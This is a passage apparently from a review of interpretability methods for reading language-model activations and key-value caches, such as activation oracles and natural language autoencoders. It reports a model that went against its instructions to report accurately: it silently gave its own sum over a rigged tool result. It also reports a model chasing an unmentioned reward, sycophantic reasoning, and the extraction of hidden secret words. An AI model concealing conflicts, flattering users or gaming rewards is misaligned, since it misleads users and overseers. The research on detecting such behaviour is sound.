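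Their explanation is that keys only have to produce the right scores, for which a few distinguishing directions are enough. Values have to remain usable after being mixed in any proportions, so their content is spread over nearly every available direction. Mistral's trained weights are consistent with this explanation. The strongest direction of its key matrix is about 36 times as strong as the weakest, compared with about 6 times for its value matrix. Researchers are therefore unlikely to find a value's content in a handful of directions. The same study found that compressing keys after rotation gave errors 41 to 64% higher than compressing them before it.

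Krishnan and Schulz found almost no redundancy between Mistral's eight key-value heads. Replacing them with seven patterns already left an error of about 28%. *KV Cache Transform Coding for Compact Storage in LLM Inference* (Staniszewski and Łańcucki, 2025) compared the keys that different heads of Llama 3.1 8B store at the same position and found that their cosine similarity was usually below 0.2. But aligning each pair of heads with the best fixed rotation raised the similarity substantially for keys and moderately for values. The two papers' findings are compatible if heads store related information in different coordinates, because a simple mixture of heads can't capture that kind of redundancy. This suggests that a decoder trained on one head's keys won't work on another's unless researchers align the two heads first.

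Staniszewski and Łańcucki at NVIDIA used this structure to compress caches by a factor of about 20 with little change in accuracy. At their highest setting, a factor of 60 to 88, Llama 3.1 8B scored 57.2 on school mathematics problems (56.8 without compression) and 60.7 on a multiple-choice knowledge test (60.5 without). Keeping approximate keys and values for every position apparently preserves accuracy better than keeping exact ones for a few, since two methods that discard whole positions scored only 44.3 and 44.8 on the knowledge test at a compression factor of just 8.

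The method leaves the first 4 and the latest 128 positions uncompressed, so the large compression ratios don't apply to the whole cache. At high ratios, accuracy can collapse if these positions are compressed too. A short question at the end of a prompt would fall within the latest 128 positions, which may be one reason the scores drop so little.

A high score also doesn't show that the remaining information is intact, or that the model can reach it. Ananthanarayanan, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics*, tested these questions separately by giving Llama and Qwen models artificial passages about invented people and things. Moderate compression badly damaged the internal representations but hardly changed the answers. False answers rose sharply near 90% compression, at about the point where every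 head had discarded the tokens containing the answer. In other failures the tokens survived, but the heads' attention patterns had become so similar that the model couldn't use those tokens. Probes could still decode information about people after compression, but not about organisations, places or, especially, animals.

*FAD-KV* (2026) comes closest in form to the sparse autoencoders that researchers use on the residual stream. For each attention head, it learns one dictionary of directions for keys and another for values, and stores each vector as a weighted sum of a few entries. Its purpose is to save memory, so the entries have no labels. Researchers could try to label them as they label autoencoder features, but a dictionary can rebuild a key accurately without dividing it into concepts people recognise.

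Services that reuse caches between the turns of a conversation have to store them. *Moment-KV* (2026) notes that a cache encodes the prompt it was built from, so a leaked cache can reveal what a user wrote.

### Training a reader on the cache

Researchers nearly always train decoders on the residual stream. *Written as a Record, Read as an Address* (Wu and Shomali, 2026) is an exception. It examines how much information an unmodified key-value cache contains that the model itself doesn't retrieve.

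In Wu and Shomali's main task, a prompt lists the contents of several boxes in lines such as "Box F has the needle." It then gives the instruction "Swap the contents of Box F and Box B" and ends with "Box F contains:". Wu and Shomali blocked the final positions from attending to any line that lists contents, but still let them attend to the swap instruction. The instruction names no items, but the model computed its keys and values after processing the lists, so those keys and values might contain the items.

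Three unmodified models with 1 to 8 billion parameters named the right item at most 6% of the time. Wu and Shomali then trained a reader for each model, a small set of extra weights active only at the question and the answer. The unmodified model still computed the cache at every training step, so training couldn't put anything new into the cache. The trained readers answered 75 to 100% of the questions correctly. Readers trained on the same data with the lists visible did much worse once the lists were hidden, scoring close to zero on the smallest model and at most 25% on the others. They had presumably learned to look the answer up in the text.

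In a second task, Wu and Shomali tested an unmodified Llama 3.1 8B on short programs. One program set a = 14, b = 18, c = 20 and d = 11, then ran a = b + 1, so the correct final value of a was 19. They replaced the cached keys and values of the last line with those from a program that had the same four numbers but ended in a = c + 1. The model then answered 21, which is c + 1, in 64% of cases, compared with under 1% without the replacement. When they also hid the line c = 20, it never answered 21, so the model was using the cached line as a pointer to where the number was.

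The cache also contained the number itself. Wu and Shomali inserted the cached last line from a program in which b was 22 and hid all four numbers. Their trained readers gave that program's answer, 23, in 47 to 51% of cases, compared with 12% for the unmodified model. The researchers traced the number mainly to a single token, the name "b" in the last line, in layers 12 to 15 of 32, where the pointer was also located.

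A position can hold information that the model rarely uses, as with the rhyme at the newline in Qwen and Llama models. A trained reader has some of the same weaknesses as a probe. Wu and Shomali can't tell whether theirs looks up a stored answer or works the answer out from other stored information. Their reader also handles only the kinds of question it was trained on, and it answers less accurately than the original model does with the full text visible.

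For most readings, then, researchers don't know how much of the content a later position receives. When the J-lens gives "unsafe" at a word in the user's message about Tylenol, "unsafe" describes the residual stream at that word. The lens partly reflects effects on later positions, but only as an average over other texts, so it doesn't show what later positions received in this conversation. To find out, researchers have to intervene, for instance by removing the "unsafe" direction from the values alone and checking whether the reply changes.

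### Asking a model about its own cache

Another way to learn what a cache contains is to change it and ask the model what it notices. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, did this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers:

1. They made a vector for a concept such as cats from the differences between activations on "Please talk about cats" and "Please talk about anything".
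2. They added the vector to the residual stream in layers 21 to 42 while the model processed the first user message and a fixed reply. This changed the keys and values that the model stored for that turn.
3. They removed the vector and kept the cache. A second user message asked whether the model detected an injected thought.
4. They started the model's answer with "The answer is" and measured the probability that the next word was "yes".

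As in the "lightning" experiment with the J-lens, the text is the same with and without the injection, so any difference in the answer must come through the cached keys and values. The text also doesn't determine the cache in this case, so a researcher who recomputed the activations from the transcript would find no trace of the injection.

With a plain description of the experiment, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%, averaged over nine concepts. Someone reading the model's written answers would have concluded that it noticed nothing. The researchers then added a document to the first message that explained how information moves through the cache and quoted the abstract of an Anthropic paper on introspection. With this document, the probability of "yes" was 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without.

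To test whether an injection makes the model more likely to say "yes" to anything, the researchers asked questions with obvious answers, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. The probability of "yes" moved by less than 0.2 percentage points. It moved by up to 8 points on matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and by up to 25.8 points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under some wordings, it moved more on these often-missed questions than on the question about injection, so some of the effect may be a general shift on questions where the model is unsure. Random vectors of the same length raised the probability of "yes" by only 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for the concept vectors under the same prompts, so the model was not reacting to just any disturbance of that size.

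The wording of the prompt strongly affected accuracy. The researchers combined four descriptions of the experiment with six choices of accompanying text, and averaged each combination's accuracy with and without an injection, so guessing would score 50%. An accurate description scored between 42% and 70%. A vague one, which asked whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", scored between 68% and 84%, scoring highest with meaningless filler text. A false description, in which the researchers claimed to have retrained the model's weights, worked about as well as the accurate one. In vgel.me's *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, an earlier write-up of the experiment, a prompt that gave the wrong location for a "cat" injection reduced the probability of "yes" from 53% to 22%.

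The same prompts had different effects on other models. With the accurate description and the explanatory document, Qwen2.5-72B scored 88.6%. Adding the document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score from 75.2% to 37.9%, mostly because the model reported an injection in 97% of the cases where there was none. The detection rate in this experiment therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, and the researchers can't yet explain why particular wordings work.

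Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also applied the logit lens at the point where the model answers. Under injection, "yes" appeared at around layer 48, and its probability came close to 100% near layer 60, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Training that discourages models from claiming to have inner states could explain the drop, but the researchers didn't test this.

They next asked the model which concept they had injected, gave it a numbered list in shuffled order, and read its preferred number at layer 62. Under the best wording, the readings carried 1.66 of the 3.17 bits of information needed to identify one of nine concepts every time. The lens reading was correct in 99.9% of cases for "programming" and 89% for "death", but never for "cats" or "bread". A bias towards certain answers raises some of these scores. Under another wording, the reading was "programming" in 43%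 of all cases, whatever the injected concept. But neither a bias nor a general sense that something was wrong could produce information about which concept was present.

The researchers claim only that the injected concept persists in the cache and that later computation reads it when answering the question. They don't claim that the model monitors its own states, and they cite work in which models that reported injections couldn't reliably distinguish them from matched changes to the input text. Under the wording that worked best for identifying the concept, the model did no better than chance at detecting that anything had happened, so identification and detection may be separate abilities.

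In a further test, a different model, fine-tuned in a way that produces broadly harmful behaviour, computed the first turn's cache, and the original model continued from it. The earlier write-up presented this as another success. In the paper, "yes" rose by only 0.8 points on the question about injection and by 11.9 points on matters of opinion, and the researchers no longer count it as detection.

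## Asking a decoder model questions about a vector

Researchers can insert an activation into a language model's input and ask in plain English what it contains. The model can answer in whole sentences, whereas a lens gives a list of words and a probe gives a yes or a no. The model that the activation comes from is called the target, and the model that answers is called the decoder. The decoder is usually a copy of the target, with or without extra training, because a copy represents information in much the same way.

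### Letting the model continue from a vector

Patchscopes, a method from Google, uses activation patching to insert an activation into a second prompt, which is designed to make the model describe it. Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?*, demonstrate it on the phrase "Diana, Princess of Wales":

1. Run the model on the phrase and save the residual stream at "Wales" after each layer.
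2. Write an inspection prompt that pairs names with descriptions, such as "Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor", and ends with the placeholder "x".
3. Run the model on the inspection prompt, but replace the residual stream at "x" in the first layer with one of the saved vectors.
4. Let the model continue. The pattern of the prompt leads it to write a description of whatever the vector represents.

Repeating this for each saved vector shows at which layer "Wales" starts to stand for the princess. In a 40-layer model, the right meaning usually appeared within the first 20 layers across people, countries and television shows.

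Researchers can vary the prompt, the position and layer where they insert the vector, and the decoder. They can also transform the vector before inserting it, so that a larger model can describe activations from a smaller one in the same family.

If researchers insert a vector for Spain at "x" in a prompt about the largest city of "x", the decoder should write "Madrid". Patchscopes did better than trained probes in the early layers on seven of eight such tasks, and probes did better in some later layers on four. The scoring helped Patchscopes, because Hussein and colleagues tried many insertion layers and counted a success if any of them produced the answer. The vector also only needs to encode "Spain", since the decoder can supply "Madrid" from what it learned in training.

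Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, developed a similar method at about the same time. They put the vector where a message would normally go and ask the model to repeat or summarise that message. The model tends to keep writing after it has used up what the vector contains. Given a description such as "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", a researcher can't tell whether the vector contained all of that or only "Mount Everest". Chen and colleagues therefore score each word:

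relevance = P(word, with the vector) − P(word, without the vector)

Both probabilities take the earlier words of the description as given. Suppose "Everest" has a probability of 0.90 with the vector and 0.05 without it, and "attraction" has 0.70 and 0.68. The scores are 0.85 and 0.02, so "Everest" comes from the vector and "attraction" mostly follows from the words before it.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of scenes from text-based games by asking which of two states an object was in. Llama 2 70B was right 60 to 80% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Its accuracy was about the same as that of a linear probe trained on 100 examples.

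### Decoding the next paragraph

*ParaScopes* applies the idea to the double newline between two paragraphs written by Llama 3.2 3B. One method, which needs no training, copies the newline's residual stream at all layers into an otherwise blank prompt, and the model then writes up to 128 tokens. The other trains a linear map from the residual stream to the vectors of SONAR, a separate system that compresses a passage into 1,024 numbers and turns them back into text.

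The researchers measured how similar the decoded text was to the paragraph the model had written. The blank prompt alone scored 0.20, the untrained method 0.43 and the trained map 0.55. For comparison, a model given only the first five tokens of the real paragraph scored 0.50, and one given the whole preceding text scored 0.82. The trained map produced text on a related subject in 76% of cases, compared with 43% for the untrained method, but only 3% of its paragraphs shared supporting facts with the original, compared with 15% for the untrained method.

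The newline therefore seems to hold the topic of the next paragraph but little of its detail. A trained map can also learn what paragraphs on a topic usually contain and fill in those details. A similar map was less successful at reading the whole response from the newline after the user's prompt. It recovered the general subject in a little over half of cases and at least minimal details in only 24%.

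In Gemma 2 9B, information about the second topic appeared late. Over 20 pairs of topics, text decoded just before the newline had an average similarity of 0.12 to the second topic, compared with 0.48 at the newline and 0.65 just after it. A researcher using this method would learn very little about the next paragraph until the model is about to write it.

### Training a decoder to answer questions

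A decoder without special training has never had a vector from elsewhere inserted into its input, so researchers have tried training one to interpret such vectors. This training requires correct answers, but nobody knows the correct description of an activation. In *LatentQA* (2024), Pan, Chen and Steinhardt got around this by giving the target model a hidden instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and recording activations from the conversation. The instruction determines the answer to a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and they trained the decoder to give that answer from the activations and the question.

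Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, wanted a decoder that could handle questions unlike those in its training. An activation oracle is a copy of the target with a small set of added weights, trained on about a million examples of three kinds:

- 64,000 questions about hidden instructions, from the LatentQA data
- 336,000 yes-or-no questions made from seven existing datasets, such as "Is this statement true?"
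- 600,000 context predictions, in which the oracle receives one or more activations and has to write the tokens just before or just after them

Context prediction needs no labels, so researchers can generate as much training data as they like from any text. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the training took about ten hours on one high-end graphics processor.

The oracle's prompt gives the layer the activations came from, then one placeholder per activation, then the question. At each placeholder, the software adds the activation v to the oracle's own residual stream h in an early layer:

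h′ = h + |h| · v / |v|

Here |h| is the length of h. If h is (3, 4) and v is (0, 20), then |h| is 5, v / |v| is (0, 1), and h′ is (3, 9). The rescaling lets one oracle accept activations from different layers, which can differ greatly in length, but it discards the length of v. Karvonen and colleagues add the vector to h because replacing h made activations grow up to 100,000-fold during training.

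### Finding what a model was trained to hide

The main tests used target models that had learned something in extra training but did not reveal it when asked. The oracles were trained only on activations from the models as they were before that extra training.

In the Taboo test, each of 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B gives hints about a secret word without writing it. Karvonen and colleagues recorded activations while the target responded to a demand for the word, then asked the oracle for it. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, which was based on the logit lens. In another test, Llama 3.3 70B followed an encoded instruction that it would not reveal. The oracle recovered the instruction in 59% of cases, and the best earlier method did so in 52%. Prompting the target did better than both on that test. A common way to do this was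 to start the user's message with "The secret is" and let the target finish it.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained six models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports, mixed with ordinary conversations. They subtracted the original model's activations from each trained model's activations on the same harmless prompt, a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The oracle described the difference, and a GPT-5 agent used the descriptions to investigate the model. The agent's reports scored about 2 out of 5, as did reports based on an existing method that needs tuning for each task. A score of 2 means the report named the subject of the training. Higher scores required recognising that something was wrong with the model, but most of the six behaved normally outside their subject.

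Training on more varied data helped. In ten of twelve combinations of model and test, the best result came from training on all three kinds of data. To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen3 oracles on 400,000 examples each. The one whose data included context prediction did better on most tests, although it saw fewer direct questions and answers. Training on the full million examples improved the results further.

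### Where else an answer could come from

A correct answer doesn't show that the decoder read the target's state. The question may suggest the answer, or the decoder may have learned it in training. The decoder may also use text inversion, reconstructing the text near the activation and answering from that, as any reader of the text could. Context prediction, which makes up 60% of an oracle's training examples, trains this skill.

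*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests for information that is available from a model's activations but not from its text. It starts with a standard benchmark of facts, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. On Llama 3.1 8B, a decoder trained on the LatentQA data averaged 64% and Patchscopes averaged 38%. The same Llama model also averaged 64% when given only the text of the prompt, so a high score on this benchmark doesn't require activations.

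They then trained another model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations. An ordinary Llama model answering from these reconstructions averaged 64%, the same as the decoder. Reconstructing the prompt could therefore account for the decoder's score, but this result doesn't show that the decoder works that way.

For a harder test, Li and colleagues trained the target model on facts about imaginary people. The prompts contained a name, and the decoder had to report what the target had learned about that person. When the facts fitted the names (a person with a Spanish name might come from Spain, for example), the LatentQA decoder gave the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, it was right 3% of the time, and its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled ones the target had learned. With invented countries and foods, it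 scored zero.

Li and colleagues also tested the reverse case, in which the decoder had learned facts that the target model had not. The decoder averaged 27% over six attributes, while a faithful one would have scored zero. Some of its correct answers may have been lucky guesses, since there were few possible answers, and others may have come from the facts it had learned, but none came from the target.

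Karvonen and colleagues ran the shuffled test on their oracles, using their own version of the dataset. Oracles for open models named about 14% of the facts, compared with 5% for untrained decoders, and the oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku named 35%. An oracle can't infer a shuffled fact from the name alone, so these oracles get some information from the activations. They still missed most of the facts, although the targets answered over 80% of the same questions when asked directly. Some of the facts may not be in the activations yet when the target has read only a name.

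### Trying the oracles on safety questions

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested the released Qwen3 oracles on new tasks in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026). Many answers were too vague to be wrong, and when questions required specifics, the oracles produced fabricated details. The oracles scored at or near chance on all three tasks that the researchers designed so that text inversion couldn't help.

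One task was to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the target began writing it. The oracle kept giving the same few numbers, whatever the problem. Another task used puzzles with a necessary fact missing. The researchers found neutral phrases that the target wrote whether or not the puzzle included the fact, so the tokens were the same and only the target's state differed. The oracle classified the two states the same way in 53 of 54 cases.

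The third task tested sycophancy, in which a model gives the answer the user seems to want. Qwen3 32B changed its answer to suit a user's preference, then justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle could hardly distinguish this reasoning from reasoning uninfluenced by a preference.

Oracles were somewhat better at explaining why a target was about to abandon a line of reasoning. Jakkli and colleagues checked these successes by editing the earlier reasoning without changing the tokens the oracles read. In one case, the original reasoning verified 17 × 23 = 391 with an algebraic identity, and the edited reasoning checked the last digit instead. The oracle's explanation changed to match, but the words "units digit" appeared just before the tokens it read. Every explanation that changed correctly repeated a nearby keyword.

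They also asked whether Qwen3 was withholding information about topics that China censors, such as the Tiananmen Square massacre. The oracle is a modified Qwen3 with the same knowledge, so it could answer without any activation. It disclosed the information more readily without one, perhaps because oracle training weakens the censorship.

Oracles had some success on tasks closer to their training. They detected a steering vector too weak to visibly change the target's text, and they were better than a text-only model at choosing between plausible reasons for a change of approach. Jakkli and colleagues think the problems can be fixed.

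### Better training and fairer scoring

In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) worked on those fixes. The team included Karvonen, a creator of the method, and Nanda, one of its critics. The team argues that some of the poor results come from how researchers counted correct answers. Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything, which gives 50% accuracy on a balanced test even if they score "Yes" higher when it is right than when it is wrong.

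The measure AUC avoids this problem. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 means no information. On one sycophancy test, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 and an AUC of 0.83. This doesn't fully answer Jakkli and colleagues, who also used AUC for sycophancy and found 0.60. They used only 20 prompts, and the two tests differ, so it is unclear which result is more typical.

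The number of positions the oracle reads also affects its score. When Bauer and colleagues asked why a target model was about to change course, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last activation and 2.10 when given the last 50. The latter score was higher than that of an ordinary Qwen model given the full text.

Bauer and colleagues' biggest improvement came from new training questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a target model's written reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part that was meant to be unanswerable from the first part's text but might be answerable from its activations. They also took activations from five neighbouring layers at once, trained on text the target model had written, and inserted the activations more strongly. On their set of eleven tests, the score above chance rose from 0.244 to 0.435, and the new questions alone accounted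 for 0.066 of the increase. They describe the new oracle as marginally more capable but substantially more usable, because it gives more specific answers and follows instructions better.

The oracle still often makes things up. One remedy is to ask the same question ten times and keep an answer only if at least eight attempts agree. On the Taboo task, this raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but left an answer for only 19.4% of cases. Asking the oracle how sure it is would be simpler, but its stated confidence may not reflect the uncertainty in its own activations, according to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026).

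Oracles have not outperformed linear probes on single, well-defined questions. When Bauer and colleagues trained oracles on narrow tasks, the oracles consistently matched probes but never did significantly better. They recommend oracles for open-ended questions, where a researcher can't say in advance what a probe should detect. They also expect oracles to do better when built from a model already trained to turn activations into prose.

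Even an accurate oracle can give the wrong impression of its target. Anthropic gives the example of a target that represents several clues that a user is Irish but has not inferred that the user is Irish. An oracle could make that inference itself and answer "Irish", which would wrongly suggest that the target had made it.

### A control procedure

Suppose researchers want to know whether an oracle can detect sycophancy from activations. They collect conversations in which half the answers are sycophantic, and test three conditions (the percentages are invented):

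1. The oracle receives the activations from each conversation and gets 78% right.
2. A second decoder, trained on the same questions, receives the text up to the same position and no activations. It gets 74% right.
3. The oracle receives activations from a different, randomly chosen conversation and gets 50% right, which is chance.

The drop from 78% to 50% shows that the oracle's answers depend on the activations, so the wording of the question can't explain the score. Text inversion is still a possible explanation, because an oracle that reconstructs the text would also fail with activations from the wrong conversation. Wrong activations might also mislead an oracle that could have answered from its own knowledge, so running the oracle without activations is also useful. Jakkli and colleagues want this to become a standard check.

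The comparison with the text-only decoder is more informative about text inversion. A 4-point gap suggests that the activations provided something the text-only decoder didn't get from the text. But with 200 conversations, the standard error of the gap would be about 4 points if the two scores were independent, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 conversations, the standard error would be about 1.3 points, and the same gap would be hard to dismiss as chance.

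Even a real gap would not show that the target had recognised its own sycophancy, because the activations might contain intermediate results that make the question easier, while the second decoder has to work everything out from the words. The gap also would not show that the target uses the information.

The 4-point difference in accuracy between the oracle and the text decoder also doesn't show how often activations matter. Suppose the oracle is right on 78 of 100 conversations and the text decoder on 74. Both might be right on 70, the oracle alone on 8 and the text decoder alone on 4. Or both might be right on 54, the oracle alone on 24 and the text decoder alone on 20. Researchers should therefore look at the individual disagreements as well as the totals.

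The 74% also doesn't prove that the oracle merely reconstructs text, because if the second decoder is a copy of the target, it computes much the same activations when it processes the same text and may answer from those. Bauer and colleagues tried a control like this once, early in their project, and found performance similar to the oracle's, though they don't consider the result reliable. They point out that if that result held on every task, oracles would be no better than a text reader for monitoring a model. Oracles would still be useful for finding out whether a particular activation contains a piece of information, and for comparing models with different training.

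Researchers can reduce some of these ambiguities by changing how they question the decoder. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether the target believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. It asks with the two options in both orders and averages the results, in case the oracle favours the option it read last. The decoder in *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) never receives a question, so the content of a question can't influence its output.

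The most direct way to rule out text inversion is to keep the text the same and change the target model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) does this with a related kind of decoder, which describes activations in prose. Three versions of each target model, each of which had learned a different secret word, processed the same user message. The message held no clue to which version was running, but the decoder named that version's word at 12 to 25% of the message's token positions.

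## Translating a vector into prose and back

Unlike activation oracles, natural language autoencoders (NLAs) can be trained without questions whose answers researchers already know. One model describes an activation in prose, a second model tries to rebuild the activation from that prose alone, and the two train together to bring the rebuilt vector closer to the original. At Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) and applied it to Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Slava Chalnev independently developed a very similar method on a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, and described it in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*.

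The verbalizing model isn't asked a question, so its prose can include things that nobody thought to ask about. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the prose mentioned a Russian-speaking user long before the reply began. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it hard to imagine which question to an oracle would have revealed this.

### The verbalizer and the reconstructor

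Both parts of an NLA start as copies of the target, the model that the activations come from. The first part is the activation verbalizer. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector and contains a placeholder, and the software replaces the placeholder's embedding with the activation. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages. In the open-model versions, the software first scales the activation to be much longer than an ordinary embedding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that this helps the activation pass through the verbalizer's early layers without changing much.

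The second copy, the activation reconstructor, keeps only the target's layers up to the one the activation came from. It processes the prose inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear map converts its activation at the last position into an estimate of the original activation. The reconstructor never receives the text the target was processing, so its only information about the original activation comes from the prose.

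An NLA reads one position at one layer. For the three Claude models, that layer is about two thirds of the way up.

### How the two models train

An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of an embedding. Training therefore begins with a supervised stage called the warm start. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut passages at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 list the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learned to write this list from the target's activation at the cut, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the list. Opus 4.5 saw only the text, so its lists are guesses about what the target represents. The researchers acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

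Each step of the main training then goes as follows:

1. Run the target on a batch of passages and record an activation h from each.
2. Sample several descriptions of each h from the verbalizer.
3. Have the reconstructor turn each description into an estimate ĥ, and calculate the squared error |h − ĥ|².
4. Update the reconstructor by ordinary regression, so that its estimate from each description moves closer to h.
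5. Update the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, so that descriptions with smaller errors become more likely.

The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because it affects the error only through the words it samples, and ordinary gradients can't pass through that sampling. Its reward is the negative of the error. Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8). From "a recipe with wine", the reconstructor produces (0.8, 0.6), with an error of 0.08. From "a legal contract", it produces (1, 0), with an error of 0.80. The rewards are therefore −0.08 and −0.80. The first is above their average of −0.44 and the second is below it, so the update makes the first description more likely and the second less likely.

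This reward doesn't require the description to be in English. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalizers degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved. To discourage this, researchers add a penalty for moving away from the verbalizer's earlier way of writing, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty. In simplified form, the reward for one description becomes

reward = −|h − ĥ|² − β log(p_now / p_start)

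where p_now is the probability that the verbalizer currently gives the description, and p_start is the probability it gave before reinforcement learning. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. It is 0.01 in a later version of the recipe for Qwen3-8B, which Bazzani and Mossing (2026) describe in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*.

Suppose a garbled string gives an error of only 0.02 but has become 1,000 times more likely than it was at the start. Its penalty is 0.01 × 6.9 = 0.07, so its reward is about −0.09. If the probability of "A recipe with wine" hasn't changed, its reward is still −0.08, which is higher. Without the penalty, the garbled string would have had the higher reward, at −0.02.

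### Fraction of variance explained

Researchers score the round trip by the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (mean squared error) / (variance)

The variance here is the mean squared distance between the activations and their average. If the error is 0.15 and the variance is 0.50, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. A reconstructor that ignored the prose and always produced the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1.

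The warm start alone typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and full training brought it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Each doubling of the number of training steps raised the score by about the same amount.

FVE compares vectors, not statements, so an FVE of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the statements in the prose are true. The unexplained 30% of the variance may also matter a great deal. The J-space part of a concept's vector, which the model uses to name the concept, made up only 6 to 7% of the variance, so an NLA could miss a part of that size and still score well.

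### A wrong tool result

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's pre-release checks on Opus 4.6 in which information moved from one position to another. A user gave the model a simple sum with the answer 491 and asked it to use a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492. Opus 4.6 answered 491 and didn't mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately.

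The researchers ran the verbalizer at positions throughout the conversation. Its prose suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and that it went back to this earlier answer when writing the reply. But a verbalizer receives a single activation, so it can't detect one position attending to another. The researchers needed a different method to check whether the model had gone back to the earlier answer.

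The researchers built an attribution graph, in which features for numbers ending in 91 were active across the original problem before the tool had returned anything. When the model wrote its answer, it attended to the tool's output, where a feature for "ends in 92" was active, but it attended more strongly to the result it had computed earlier.

The prose also referred to deception and to an incorrect result, but only at the position of the reported answer, not at earlier positions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore think that the model registered the discrepancy as it wrote the number and had not planned to deceive the user. A researcher who read only the answer's position could easily have concluded that the deception was planned.

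### Editing the prose

Since the reconstructor turns prose into vectors, researchers can change a few words in a description and test whether the target's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tried this on the carrot couplet from the original rhyme study. At the newline after the first line, the prose for Opus 4.6 repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor R, and took the difference:

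δ = R(edited prose) − R(original prose)

They then added δ to the target's residual stream h at the newline:

h ← h + α |h| · δ / |δ|

Here α sets the strength of the edit. Using the difference between two reconstructions cancels any errors they share. At strengths of 0.5 and above, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house", in roughly equal numbers. The edit worked only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as a line ending in "a mouse in a house of a cat".

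A simpler intervention, replacing the newline's activation with the reconstruction from the edited prose, had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently made Haiku 3.5 produce "mouse", with an NLA trained at the layer where the original study had located the plan. The plan in Opus 4.6 may therefore have its main effect at a different layer from the one the NLA reads, or it may be spread over several positions.

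A vector built from prose full of the word "mouse" might also just make the model more likely to write "mouse", whatever it had planned. Another experiment by the team avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number between 0 and 100. Without the formula, Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward.

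The prose for the vector at the end of the formula stated that even numbers earned a reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty", averaged the resulting vectors over five descriptions, and added the average at that position alone. The model then gave odd numbers far more often. Adding a random vector had less effect. Every answer was still a number. The edit didn't mention odd numbers, so it can't have worked by making the words of the answer more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the prose captured what the model believed about the reward, and that this belief influenced its choice.

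Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, think the experiment supports a weaker conclusion. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may react to it as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The result shows that something at that position affects the choice of number, but this could be a belief, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output, all of which would respond to the edit in the same way.

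The behaviour itself is also fragile. Changing the size of the reward in the formula greatly changed how often the model gave even numbers, and the experiment didn't appear to replicate through Anthropic's public interface. The two edits are convincing evidence that the prose has some causal connection to the output, but much weaker evidence of how often a typical sentence in the prose is correct.

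### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld mainly criticize the training objective. A description can contain enough information to pick out an activation and still be wrong about what the activation represents, and the reconstruction error doesn't distinguish such a description from a correct one.

Chalnev's results show how inaccurate a description can be even when reconstruction works well. In a word problem about Alice giving apples to Bob, the description of one activation was about Sarah giving away marbles. Yet when Chalnev converted descriptions back into vectors and compared each with a pool of 1,000 activations, the nearest match was the right one 95.7% of the time. The prose preserved the structure of the situation (a female character gives away some countable objects), and the reconstructor evidently needs little more than that.

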